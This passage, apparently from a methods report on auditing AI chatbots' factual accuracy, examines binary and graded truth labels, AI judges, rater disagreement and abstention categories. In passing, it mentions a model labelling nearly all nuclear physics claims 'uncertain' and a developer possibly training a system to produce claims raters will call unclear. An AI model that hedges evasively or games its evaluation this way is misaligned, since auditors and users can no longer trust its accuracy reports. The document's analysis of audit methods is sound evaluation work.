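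Evans and colleagues suggest a way to apply a narrow standard to some omissions. A user can ask the system whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind, or whether an independent auditing firm would judge its last few answers misleading. If the system wrongly says no, it has made a false statement that an evaluator can check. An auditor could ask such questions after each answer in the sample, but this would test how the system behaves when challenged, and many users never challenge it.

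## Forced true-or-false verdicts

In the simplest labelling scheme, raters must label every claim either "true" or "false". The falsehood rate is then the share of claims labelled "false", with no weights or excluded claims to explain.

Two labels also make systems easier to compare. Suppose an auditor allows a third label, "unclear", and finds that one system's claims are 3% false and 2% unclear, while another's are 2% false and 6% unclear. Readers can't say which system did better until they decide how bad an unclear claim is. With two labels, the auditor has already made that decision.

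Raters can also use a middle label to avoid a long search or an unpopular verdict. A model can do the same, like the system that called nearly all of ProClaim-eval's nuclear physics claims "uncertain". A developer might even train a system to make claims that raters will call unclear. Removing the middle label prevents all of this, but the doubtful claims remain in the sample and still need a verdict.

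### Default rules

Evidence can support a claim, contradict it or leave it in doubt, so an auditor with only two labels has to put doubtful claims under one of them. Raters follow a default rule to decide which one. In *NewsBench*, Wilde and colleagues reserve "false" for clear contradictions, so every doubtful claim counts as true, whereas ProClaim-eval counts a claim as false unless the evidence supports it.

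Raters have good reason to give AI systems the benefit of the doubt. Publishing a "false" verdict means accusing a named company's product of an error, so the rater should be able to point to the evidence. The resulting error rate also has a fairly definite meaning, since it counts only clear falsehoods.

Under this rule, a verdict of "true" means little, because a claim and its denial can both receive it. In 2015, when leading economists were divided, raters would have marked both "a $15 minimum wage would substantially lower employment" and its denial true. Two systems that contradicted each other would both have had perfect scores.

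A default rule that counts a claim as true unless the evidence clearly contradicts it still leaves borderline cases, because "clearly" is vague. Suppose an expert checks the claim that "most states" openly criticise the UN Security Council's legitimacy, and finds such criticism from 60 of the 193 member governments. She could mark the claim false because 60 is not most, or true because she has no evidence about the other 133.

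### Expert agreement in NewsBench

The experts in *NewsBench* had better information than many raters get. They saw each claim with the user's question, the full answer and its date, so they could tell which country or period the claim referred to and judge it by what was known at the time. They could also search for outside sources. Their agreement was still low, with an alpha of 0.39 on the test set.

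Experts agreed much more on the audit's other tasks. On the test sets, alpha was 0.83 for classifying the type of source an answer cited and 0.72 for judging whether an answer was politically neutral. One likely reason experts agreed more about neutrality than about truth is that the neutrality raters followed a flowchart with separate standards for different types of question, while the fact-checkers had one general threshold to interpret. When Wilde and colleagues refined the guidelines for classifying sources, alpha on the validation set rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Specific rules for words such as "most" and "all" might also improve agreement on facts, although the tasks differ in other ways.

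### The AI judge and its disputed flags

The verdicts for the full audit came from an AI judge that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and could search the web. Wilde and colleagues calibrated the judge on about 200 claims and tested it on about 300 others. Its F1 score was 0.69 with the two verdicts weighted equally and 0.75 with each weighted by how common it was. Its acceptances were more reliable than its rejections, and it tended to reject too many claims.

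The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many. Let *a* be the share of expert-accepted claims that the judge also accepted, and *r* the share of expert-rejected claims that it also rejected. The average of the two was 0.75, and the judge matched 74% of the gold labels overall. If a fifth of the claims were false, as the researchers intended, then

(a + r) / 2 = 0.75 and 0.8a + 0.2r = 0.74

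which gives *a* ≈ 0.73 and *r* ≈ 0.77. The judge caught about three-quarters of the false claims but also rejected about 27% of the claims that the experts accepted.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of a judge's quality here, because a judge that always answered "true" would have matched about 80% of the gold labels without catching any false claims. *Introducing NewsBench*, the launch post from Forum AI, which ran the audit, gives a single figure of 86% for the judges' agreement with the experts. Agreement on factual claims alone was 74%.

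The judge must have rejected a smaller share of sound claims in the full audit than in the test. If it had rejected 27% of all sound claims, every system would have had a false-claim rate above 25%, but the highest was 4.30%. The sound claims in the test were presumably much harder to judge than ordinary ones, so an auditor can't correct the published rates with the test's error rates.

A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, either the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous and had an identifiable flaw, like the "all restrictions" claim about Iran's missile programme. Including the flags that the experts had confirmed from the start, Wilde and colleagues concluded that roughly 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

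These two percentages imply that the experts confirmed about 62% of the flags, that the review found another 23% correct or defensible, and that 15% were plainly wrong. If the flags in the full audit split the same way, the 4.30% for Claude Opus 4.7 would consist of about 2.7 points that experts would confirm at once, 1.0 that they would find defensible on review, and 0.6 that were mistakes. This estimate does not include false claims that the judge missed.

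"Defensible" is also a more lenient test than the default rule, which counts an ambiguous claim as true. Under that rule, a judge that flags an ambiguous claim has made an error, however good the reasons. The experts' instructions were to give AI systems the benefit of the doubt, but the judge sometimes didn't, and the published rates are based on the judge's verdicts.

### From false claims to failed answers

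The audit covered the versions of four systems available on 10 May 2026. All four could search the web, ran at a high reasoning setting and had the same instruction to answer accurately and concisely and to say when they were uncertain. Wilde and colleagues report these results:

| System | False-claim rate | Claims per answer | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.85% | 13.9 | 8.9% |
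| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.07% | 11.5 | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.62% | 19.0 | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30% | 17.0 | 41.1% |

ChatGPT's lead is large, but GPT-5.5 was also part of the judge. A judge may miss errors it would make itself, or rule in favour of doubtful wording that resembles its own. Web searches reduce this risk but don't remove it. A second judge built on another company's model would show whether ChatGPT still leads.

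The worst system depends on the unit. Claude had the highest rate of false claims, but Grok had slightly more answers with at least one, partly because its answers contained more claims. If each claim in an answer had the same independent chance *p* of being false, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contained at least one false claim would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This gives 53% for Claude's figures and 11% for ChatGPT's. The actual shares are lower, probably because false claims cluster in the same answers and answers vary in length.

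The same formula shows how strict verdicts on doubtful claims affect the share of answers that fail. Suppose that each answer contains 15 claims, and that 1% of claims are clearly false and another 1% are doubtful. One claim judged false fails the whole answer, even if the other 14 are accurate. If doubtful claims count as true, the false-claim rate is 1% and about 14% of answers fail. If they count as false, the rate rises to 2% and about 26% of answers fail. Both measures roughly double, but the false-claim rate rises by one percentage point and the share of failed answers by about twelve.

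Publicity tends to use the share of answers that contain an error, which is larger than the share of claims that are false. Averaged over the four systems, about 3% of claims were false, but Forum AI announced that about 30% of all answers contained a factual error. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one. These figures are useful to someone who wants to know whether a whole answer is right, but a reader could easily take them to mean that a third of what chatbots say about elections is false.

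Some of the example errors Forum AI gives are beyond dispute. Gemini put the rise in premiums for Affordable Care Act health insurance in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. A less clear example is Grok's claim that US assessments had found no "effective" Iranian navy or air force still operational, while public reporting described Iran's forces as degraded but not destroyed. It is arguable whether a badly degraded navy is still effective, and a rater who followed the default rule could have marked the claim true.

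### Choosing between two reasonable verdicts

Many audits have no default rule for claims where both verdicts seem reasonable, so raters have to pick one in their own way. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how this affects tests of AI judges. They call a rating indeterminate if the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that a rater may consider more than one answer correct. A forced choice is an instruction to select only one answer.

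An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, models how such a rater's opinion becomes a single verdict. A rater's response set is all the verdicts she would consistently accept if she worked carefully. For a true-or-false question, the set can be "true" only, "false" only or both. The rater may make a mistake, such as overlooking one reading of the claim. She then picks one verdict from those that remain, and the auditor sees only that verdict.

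The statement that "Lawson was first established in 1975" can illustrate this, since it is true of the Japanese company and false of the older brand. Suppose that 10% of raters accept only "true", 10% accept only "false" and 80% consider both verdicts reasonable. If nobody slips, the share of votes for "false" is

0.10 + s × 0.80

where *s* is how often raters who accept both verdicts pick "false". The result depends heavily on *s*:

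| How often raters who accept both pick "false" | Votes for "false" | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | True |
| 30% of the time | 34% | True |
| 70% of the time | 66% | False |
| Always | 90% | False |

When *s* rises from 30% to 70%, the gold label changes from true to false, although no rater has changed her mind about Lawson. Raters might lean towards "false" because they worry about missing an error, or towards "true" because they worry about making an unfair accusation. The wording of the auditor's instructions could push them either way.

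A default rule fixes *s*. Under the *NewsBench* rule, raters who accept both verdicts should always vote "true", so *s* is zero (the first row) and the 10% who vote "false" are those who accept only that verdict. The opposite rule gives the last row. The low agreement among the *NewsBench* experts suggests that a written rule does not keep *s* at zero in practice.

Most audits use small panels, which makes the effect less abrupt but doesn't remove it. With three raters per claim, the chance of a majority for "false" is 27% if each rater has a 34% chance of voting that way, and 73% if each has a 66% chance. Suppose a sample of 1,000 claims contains 30 clear falsehoods and 20 claims like the one about Lawson. The expected falsehood rate is then about 3.5% if the raters lean towards "true" and 4.5% if they lean towards "false". That difference is about twice the gap between Gemini and Grok in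 the *NewsBench* results.

Guerdan and colleagues write the full model, including slips, as

O = F(Eθ)

θ lists the share of raters with each response set, E contains the probabilities of slips, F contains the probabilities of picking each verdict from a set, and O is the resulting split of votes. If a tenth of the raters who would accept both verdicts about Lawson forget that the company dates from 1975, and so accept only "false", the vote for "false" rises from 34% to about 40% when *s* is 30%.

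The votes alone don't determine θ. A 66–34 split in favour of "true" could come from the raters just described, most of whom accept both verdicts, or from a panel in which 66% accept only "true" and 34% accept only "false". The first split reflects a wording problem that a clearer claim would fix, while the second reflects a real disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same votes when raters may find more combinations of answers reasonable than there are labels to choose from.

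In the model, all raters slip equally often and pick from the same set with the same probabilities. Real raters differ in strictness, as the *NewsBench* experts did, so *s* is better read as an average over the panel.

### Selecting an AI judge

Auditors usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human gold labels, and forced choice can distort this test. Suppose human raters split over the Lawson claim as above and pick "false" 30% of the time when they accept both verdicts. The gold label is then "true". One AI judge, asked repeatedly, accepts each verdict, or both, as often as the raters do. But when it accepts both, it picks "false" 70% of the time, so its usual answer is "false" and it fails the test on this claim. A second judge never detects the claim's other reading, always answers "true" and passes.

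The result reverses if we compare the verdicts that each would accept. Among the human raters, 90% accept "true" and 90% accept "false". The first judge accepts both verdicts at the same rates as the raters, so its squared error is 0. The second always accepts "true" and never accepts "false", so its squared error is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 0.82.

Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, a judge selected by its agreement with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than one selected by comparing response sets.

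Guerdan and colleagues explain their method in the earlier version, which covers eight of the models. They took human ratings of properties such as factual consistency, relevance and toxicity from existing datasets. They then asked each model to rate the same items ten times when told to choose a single answer and ten times when told to choose every reasonable answer. Finally, they measured how well a selected judge would perform at content filtering and prevalence estimation. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to block, and its decisions should match those people would make. In prevalence estimation, it estimates the share of outputs with some property, as an auditor does when calculating a falsehood rate.

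The models differed widely in how they handled a forced choice. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the researchers estimated how often each model would also have accepted "fluent" when it had picked the negative answer, and the estimates ranged from 10% to 53%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement for this task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. An error even a tenth that size would obscure the differences between most of the systems in *NewsBench*.

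Forced choice sometimes led to the right judge. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, the same model ranked first by agreement and by accuracy of the estimated share. Measures that compared the whole split of votes, not just the majority verdict, did better than the others. The best of them nearly matched the response-set method, but fell behind once human raters who had picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one about 20% to 30% of the time.

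The main weakness of the experiments is that the datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how often human raters would have accepted a second answer, and they varied the assumption over the range they had measured in the models. The results show how large the problem could be, but its actual size depends on how often people would accept a second answer. Several of the models are also old, and newer ones may resolve doubtful cases more like people do.

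### Letting raters select every reasonable verdict

An auditor can avoid forced choice by asking raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable. The auditor can then report the share of raters who accept "false" for each claim and the share who accept only "false". For the Lawson claim, these shares are 90% and 10%. The auditor can also calculate two falsehood rates for a whole sample. The lower rate counts claims for which most raters accept only "false", while the higher rate counts all claims for which most raters accept "false", alone or with other verdicts. In the sample of 1,000 claims, these rates would be 3% and 5%, regardless of which verdicts raters would pick if they were allowed only one.

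Guerdan and colleagues also propose a cheaper method for auditors who already have forced-choice votes. The auditor collects both kinds of rating for a small part of the sample and uses them to estimate what the other votes conceal. In the Lawson example with a 66–34 split, 56 of the 66 points for "true" come from raters who also accept "false", which is about 85%. An auditor who knew this percentage could calculate the share of raters who accept "false" as

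0.34 + 0.66 × 0.85 ≈ 0.90

In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to select judges almost as well as a full set of response-set ratings would have.

The shortcut suits a truthfulness audit less well than it suits some other tasks. Guerdan and colleagues let the percentage differ between tasks but kept it the same for every item within a task. An audit mixes claims for which almost nobody would accept both verdicts, such as "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth", with claims like the one about Lawson. A single percentage would overstate the doubt about the first kind and understate it for the second. An auditor could reduce the problem by estimating separate percentages for precise and vague claims.

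Selecting every reasonable verdict takes raters more thought, which Guerdan and colleagues expect could raise the cost of human ratings. Raters in a hurry can also tick both labels to avoid deciding, which partly defeats the purpose of offering only two. Asking for a reason with each verdict would discourage this, because raters would have to describe one reading on which the claim is true and another on which it is false. Without reasons, an auditor who sees both boxes ticked can't tell whether the experts are divided, the wording is vague or the claim is only partly true.

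## Graded truth scales

If an auditor offers more than two labels, raters can record that a claim is half true. Fact-checkers have rated politicians' statements on graded scales since 2007, and researchers have measured how well their ratings agree. Most of the evidence therefore concerns politicians' claims rather than AI answers, but an auditor who adopts a graded scale would face the same difficulties.

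### PolitiFact's levels and the Post's Pinocchios

PolitiFact uses a six-level "Truth-O-Meter". Its founding editor set out the definitions in Adair's *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013):

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
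| Mostly False | Contains some truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

A writer researches the statement and recommends a rating, and at least three editors decide. If a statement contains several factual assertions, they look at each one and then rate the whole statement, without a formula for combining the parts.

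The Washington Post's Fact Checker column rates claims on a scale of one to four Pinocchios. One means some shading of the facts, two mean significant omissions or exaggerations, three mean a significant factual error or obvious contradictions, and four mean "whoppers". The definition of three comes from the website of Glenn Kessler, the column's longtime writer, and the others come from the journalism institute Poynter (2015). A true claim can earn a Geppetto Checkmark.

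### Several quantities on one scale

The definitions of PolitiFact's six levels use different criteria at different points on the scale, so the levels are not equal steps away from the truth. True and Mostly True statements are both accurate and differ only in how much they leave out, while False and Pants on Fire statements are both inaccurate and differ only in how absurd they are. Ratings in the middle depend on both the amount of false content and the harm done by omissions. An earlier set of definitions, also by Adair, described a Half True statement as accurate but incomplete. The 2013 version uses "partially accurate", so the level now also covers statements with false parts.

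PolitiFact also puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so a politician who can't back up a claim may get a low rating even if nobody has shown the claim to be wrong.

The Washington Post's Pinocchio ratings also reflect more than how false a claim is. Michael Dobbs, who proposed the column in 2007, wanted longer noses for more egregious claims, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*. Political Wire's *Bottomless Pinocchios* (2018) reported that the Post had added a "Bottomless Pinocchio" that year for claims that had earned three or four Pinocchios and that President Trump had repeated at least 20 times. Repeating a claim doesn't make it more false, though it may make the politician more blameworthy.

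A mixed scale can still suit journalism, since readers may want a single judgement of how badly a politician behaved. In Duke Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), Adair concedes that reducing a complex fact-check to Half True is subjective, but thinks it helps people who won't read 1,000 words. Auditors have more reason to worry about this subjectivity, because two raters may agree on every fact about a claim and still choose different levels if one cares more about omissions.

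### Agreement between fact-checkers

Fact-checkers agree least in the middle of the scale. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Post's column and found that both had rated only about one statement in ten. The two outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the range of Half True and Mostly False. Lim's 2017 draft put Cohen's kappa at 0.52, according to Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites the published paper for an agreement of 0.47.

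*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's and the Washington Post's ratings of statements Donald Trump made during his first term as president. Across the 109 statements rated on both scales, the correlation was 0.451, so one outlet's ratings account for about a fifth of the variation in the other's (0.451² ≈ 0.20). The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the number of Pinocchios the Post gave to statements PolitiFact rated Half True seemed random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had received an award for donating land in New York State.

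The Post's database contained only false or misleading statements, and Markowitz and colleagues received only those rated two to four Pinocchios. This probably lowered the correlation, because it excluded the true statements that the outlets would have agreed on most easily.

It also weakens the evidence for the study's more reassuring result, that the outlets agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true or false. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, only one turned up in the Post's database. The other 63 may be missing because the Post considered them true, because it never checked them, or because the search found only verbatim matches. Markowitz and colleagues also searched Snopes and FactCheck.org for 100 statements with ratings from across PolitiFact's scale. They found no disagreements about whether a statement was true or false, but Snopes had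 checked only eight of the statements and FactCheck.org only 21.

A much larger comparison also found little outright contradiction. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and August 2022. They treated PolitiFact's False and Pants on Fire as one rating. Of 749 Snopes claims with a match, 521, or 69.6%, had identical ratings. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

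| Reason | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | Snopes can label an item "Miscaptioned" or "Satire" |
| The outlets focused on different things | 59 | Congress did not raise its own pay by 21%, but its office budgets grew. Snopes said False, PolitiFact Mostly False |
| The claims were not the same | 57 | One said five people died in the January 2021 Capitol riot, the other that only one died that day |
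| The outlets checked at different times | 13 | Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX's vaccination unproven, and PolitiFact called it false three days later |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 | The outlets read the word "anyone" differently |

The contradiction concerned Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

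Lee and colleagues count only this case as a real contradiction. For an audit, the 59 differences in focus also matter, because the outlets knew the same facts about Congress and still gave different ratings. The 57 mismatched claims are not disagreements, and excluding them leaves 692 claims. Of these, 75% had identical ratings and 9% had different ratings because of focus or interpretation. The true figures may differ somewhat, since the researchers did not read the 521 identically rated pairs to check that the claims matched.

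Fact-checkers agreed less often in a study where they had to rate every article on a list. Allen and colleagues hired three experienced professional fact-checkers to research 207 news articles, drawn from a set that Facebook's software had selected partly because they seemed likely to mislead. Each rated the article's central claim "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three chose different labels for 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38.

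The three fact-checkers also answered seven questions about each article on seven-point scales. When Allen and colleagues averaged these answers into one accuracy score, the fact-checkers' scores had an average correlation of 0.62 (0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones). Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the fact-checkers had first completed 20 trial articles, and a discussion of their differences revealed reasoned disagreements. But each fact-checker decided what an article's central claim was, so they may sometimes have judged different claims. An auditor who extracts the claims first would avoid this problem.

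### Why the studies seem to conflict

| Study | Raters | Items compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and the Post | About one statement in ten | Agreement of 0.47, weaker in the middle |
| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact and the Post | 109 statements by Trump | Correlation of 0.451 |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 matched claims | 69.6% identical, one contradiction |
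| Allen and colleagues | Three hired professionals | 207 articles | 49.3% unanimous, kappa of 0.38 |

The figures measure different things. The 69.6% is raw agreement. Most claims that Snopes and PolitiFact check turn out to be false or mostly false, so the two would often match by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. The unanimity figure is stricter than the others because it requires three people to agree instead of two.

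The claims were also selected differently. Snopes and PolitiFact choose what to check, and the comparison covers only claims that both chose, whereas the hired fact-checkers could not skip articles for being hard to judge.

In these studies, one outlet seldom calls a claim true when another calls it false, but they often choose neighbouring levels. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on how researchers group the levels. In the 2017 draft, Lim reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017) checked the data and found no claim that had received the top rating from one outlet and either of the two lowest ratings from the other.

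The opposites appeared because Lim had divided each scale in two. He put PolitiFact's True, Mostly True and Half True in the upper half, with the Post's Geppetto Checkmark and one or two Pinocchios, and everything else in the lower half. Four of the supposed opposites were claims rated Mostly False by PolitiFact and two Pinocchios by the Post, and another three were rated Half True and three Pinocchios. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, objected that two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False. If so, some of the differences came from converting between the scales.

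Michelle Amazeen's earlier study of political advertisements found much more consistency, but it treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same, so it counted ratings of Mostly False and two Pinocchios as agreement.

### Three, six or 101 levels

Finer scales might help if raters disagree because no available level fits their opinion. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) tested this with about 600 US workers on a crowdsourcing site. The study used 120 statements by American politicians that PolitiFact had rated and 60 by Australian politicians that the broadcaster ABC had rated, with equal numbers at each truth level. Workers could search the web, but the search engine hid the two outlets' pages. Each worker used one scale: three levels, six levels, or a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale, giving 5,400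 judgements in total.

The number of levels made little difference to how much workers agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131 on all three scales, close to chance. Many workers used the slider as a coarser scale. About 35% of their scores were multiples of ten, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100. Only 25% of those who started the slider version completed it successfully, compared with 35% for the three-level version.

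The averages of ten workers' ratings were more informative than individual ratings. They tended to rise with the experts' ratings, but workers had trouble telling Pants on Fire from False, and the averages for neighbouring PolitiFact levels never differed significantly. When Roitero and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six levels into two, one for truer statements and one for falser ones, the averages for the two groups differed clearly on every scale.

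Because these workers were not experts and agreed so little, the experiment can't show whether trained fact-checkers would benefit from more levels. But it does show that the scale can shift the results. The same statements received average scores that leaned towards the false end on the three-level scale and towards the true end on the other two. An auditor who called every claim below the midpoint false would probably have reported more falsehoods with three levels than with six.

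### Turning ratings into a falsehood rate

Calculating a falsehood rate requires counting the false claims, but a graded scale doesn't by itself determine which claims are false. An auditor can choose a cut-off and treat every claim below it as false, or give each level a score and average the scores. Averaging requires knowing how far apart the levels are.

Suppose two AI systems each make 1,000 claims:

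| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 960 | 940 |
| Half true | 20 | 50 |
| False | 20 | 10 |
| Rate if only "false" counts | 2% | 1% |
| Rate if "half true" also counts | 4% | 6% |

System B is better under the first cut-off and worse under the second. Averaging doesn't avoid the choice. If a false claim scores 1, a true claim 0 and a half-true claim *h*, then

average = *h* × (rate if half true also counts) + (1 − *h*) × (rate if only false counts)

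With equal steps, *h* is 0.5 and A is ahead, with an average of 3.0% against 3.5% for B. If a half-true claim is only a fifth as bad as a false one, the averages are 2.4% for A and 2.0% for B, so B is ahead. The order changes at *h* = 1/3. Evans and colleagues proposed using a power to stop half-truths from outweighing lies, and choosing that power also sets the step size. With a power of 4, a claim with an accuracy of 0.5 counts as one-sixteenth of a falsehood, which again puts B ahead.

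An auditor can also use the formula to compare two systems without choosing step sizes. If one system has the higher rate at every possible cut-off, it also has the higher average under any scores that rise from true to false. The auditor can therefore publish the rate at each cut-off and rank the two systems with confidence only when every cut-off gives the same ranking.

Equal steps on the full PolitiFact scale, with True at 0 and Pants on Fire at 1, would give a claim rated False a score of only 0.8, because the last step is reserved for absurd claims. A system whose claims were all plainly false would therefore average only 0.8, so an auditor should merge the two lowest levels before averaging. *Fact or Fiction?*, a Post graphic by Downs, Kessler and Zamora, assumed equal steps when it listed each candidate's average number of Pinocchios. One claim with four Pinocchios and one with none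 have the same average as two claims with two each.

Such averages can't serve as falsehood rates, because fact-checkers pick claims that look suspicious. Fact-checkers also differ in how they select claims. In the data of Lee and colleagues, Snopes found a claim true or mostly true in 28.65% of its fact-checks, compared with 10.95% for PolitiFact.

Averaging also causes problems when an auditor merges several raters' verdicts on one claim. Roitero and colleagues point out that the median, or middle verdict, is the standard choice for ordered levels but discards information. Suppose four raters choose Pants on Fire and six choose False for one claim, while six choose False and four choose True for another. The median is False for both. If the levels run from 0 for Pants on Fire to 5 for True, the means are 0.6 and 2.6, which preserves the difference. Means also matched the experts' ratings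 better than medians did in the experiment.

But a mean of 2.6 is close to the middle of the scale, so the second claim looks half true although nobody gave it that rating. It might be contested. An auditor who reports only the mean can't distinguish it from a claim that all ten raters consider half true.

A cut-off can't remove the underlying disagreement either. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 laypeople to rate the same 207 articles from the headline and opening sentence, and formed groups of 26, half Democrats and half Republicans. They looked for the cut-off in a group's average rating that best predicted whether the professionals' most common verdict was "true". The best cut-off was slightly above the midpoint and moved a little as they changed the share of articles on which the professionals had been unanimous. It correctly predicted whether that verdict was "true" for 82.6% of articles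 when the professionals had been unanimous on all of them, and for 74.2% when they had been unanimous on none.

### Separate scales for accuracy, evidence and expert agreement

Since much of the difficulty comes from combining several quantities, an auditor could rate them separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, does something similar. Under its 2010 guidance, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, report authors describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use both to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

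The IPCC expresses probability on another scale. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors use these terms only when they can estimate a probability, and the guidance warns against reading confidence levels as probabilities. The IPCC's 2021 report says it is likely that the proportion of tropical cyclones that are major ones has increased over the past four decades. The report assigns only low confidence to long-term trends in the frequency of all tropical cyclones. If an AI system states flatly that cyclones have become more frequent over the past century, an auditor has reason to call the statement overconfident, but the low confidence rating doesn't show that it is false.

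The confidence level has the same problem as other mixed scales, because it combines evidence and agreement in one rating. Medium confidence could mean that there is plenty of evidence but researchers interpret it differently, or that there is little evidence but they agree about it. An auditor who borrows the scheme should keep the separate ratings for evidence and agreement alongside any combined level.

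Applied to three claims from earlier sections, separate scales might give these results:

| Claim | Accuracy | Evidence | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at 2 p.m. (it leaves at 1.57) | Three minutes out | Robust | High |
| A $15 minimum wage by 2020 would substantially lower low-wage employment | No verdict | Limited for such a large rise | Low, with experts on both sides |
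| AI will substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years | No verdict | Limited | Most experts unsure |

On a single scale, a rater might call all three "half true". That would be reasonable for the train, but nobody has established how accurate the other two are. With separate scales, the auditor can calculate the falsehood rate from the accuracy column alone, report how many claims have no verdict, and use the other columns to show why.

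Raters may give nearly the same answers to questions meant to measure different qualities. The seven questions in the study by Allen and colleagues included whether an article was true, reliable, objective and free of bias. The answers were almost interchangeable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, where 1 means that all the questions rank the articles identically. The questions may have been too similar, or raters may have formed one overall impression and repeated it seven times. Using more scales also means more work for raters. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) cites research by La Barbera and colleagues showing that crowd workers already prefer scales with fewer levels.

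Raters are more likely to keep the scales separate if each rating has its own source. They can judge accuracy by comparing the claim with a record such as a timetable, evidence by listing the relevant studies, and expert agreement from a poll or a published assessment. A rater who finds neither a poll nor an assessment should leave the expert agreement rating blank, because a guess about what experts think would be influenced by the rater's overall impression of the claim.

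## Abstention categories

Raters can't place some claims on a truth scale, either because nobody has found the evidence or because there is nothing to check, as with matters of taste. An abstention category lets a rater decline to call such a claim true or false and give the reason. The auditor needs the reason to decide whether more searching might settle the claim.

Two fact-checking datasets build these reasons into their labels. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, used claims that journalists had already investigated. JSFactCheckBench is the set of claims from AI answers that Niwa and colleagues checked. All four examples below come from these datasets or their guidelines:

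| Reason for abstaining | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough evidence | "Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994" | A wider search, or a record that nobody has published yet |
| Conflicting evidence | "Face masks cause hypoxia" | A narrower claim, a reason to trust one source over another, or new research |
| Too vague | "Ohio is the best state" | A criterion for "best", if the rest of the answer supplies one |
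| Not a factual claim | "The government should be more transparent" | Nothing, so the auditor should leave it out of the falsehood rate and report how many such claims there were |

In the mask example, the evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A rater could resolve this by asking who the claim is about. Withholding a verdict on a vague claim resembles the supervaluationist treatment of borderline cases.

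### The labels in AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, one annotator wrote questions, answered them from web sources and chose a verdict. A second annotator chose a verdict after seeing only the claim, some details about its origin, and the first annotator's questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. If the verdicts still differed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim.

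The four main labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". About 8% of the claims are labelled as having too little evidence, and 6.5% as having conflicting evidence. An auditor shouldn't expect the same shares in AI answers, because journalists tend to pick false claims to investigate. The discarded disputes probably also included many doubtful claims, and the researchers had removed opinions and predictions at the start.

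The conflicting class covers two different problems, sources that disagree and accurate claims that mislead, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed. In Alice's case, the rater already knows everything relevant and has no reason to abstain. An auditor who borrows these labels should separate the two problems and count Alice's claim as misleading.

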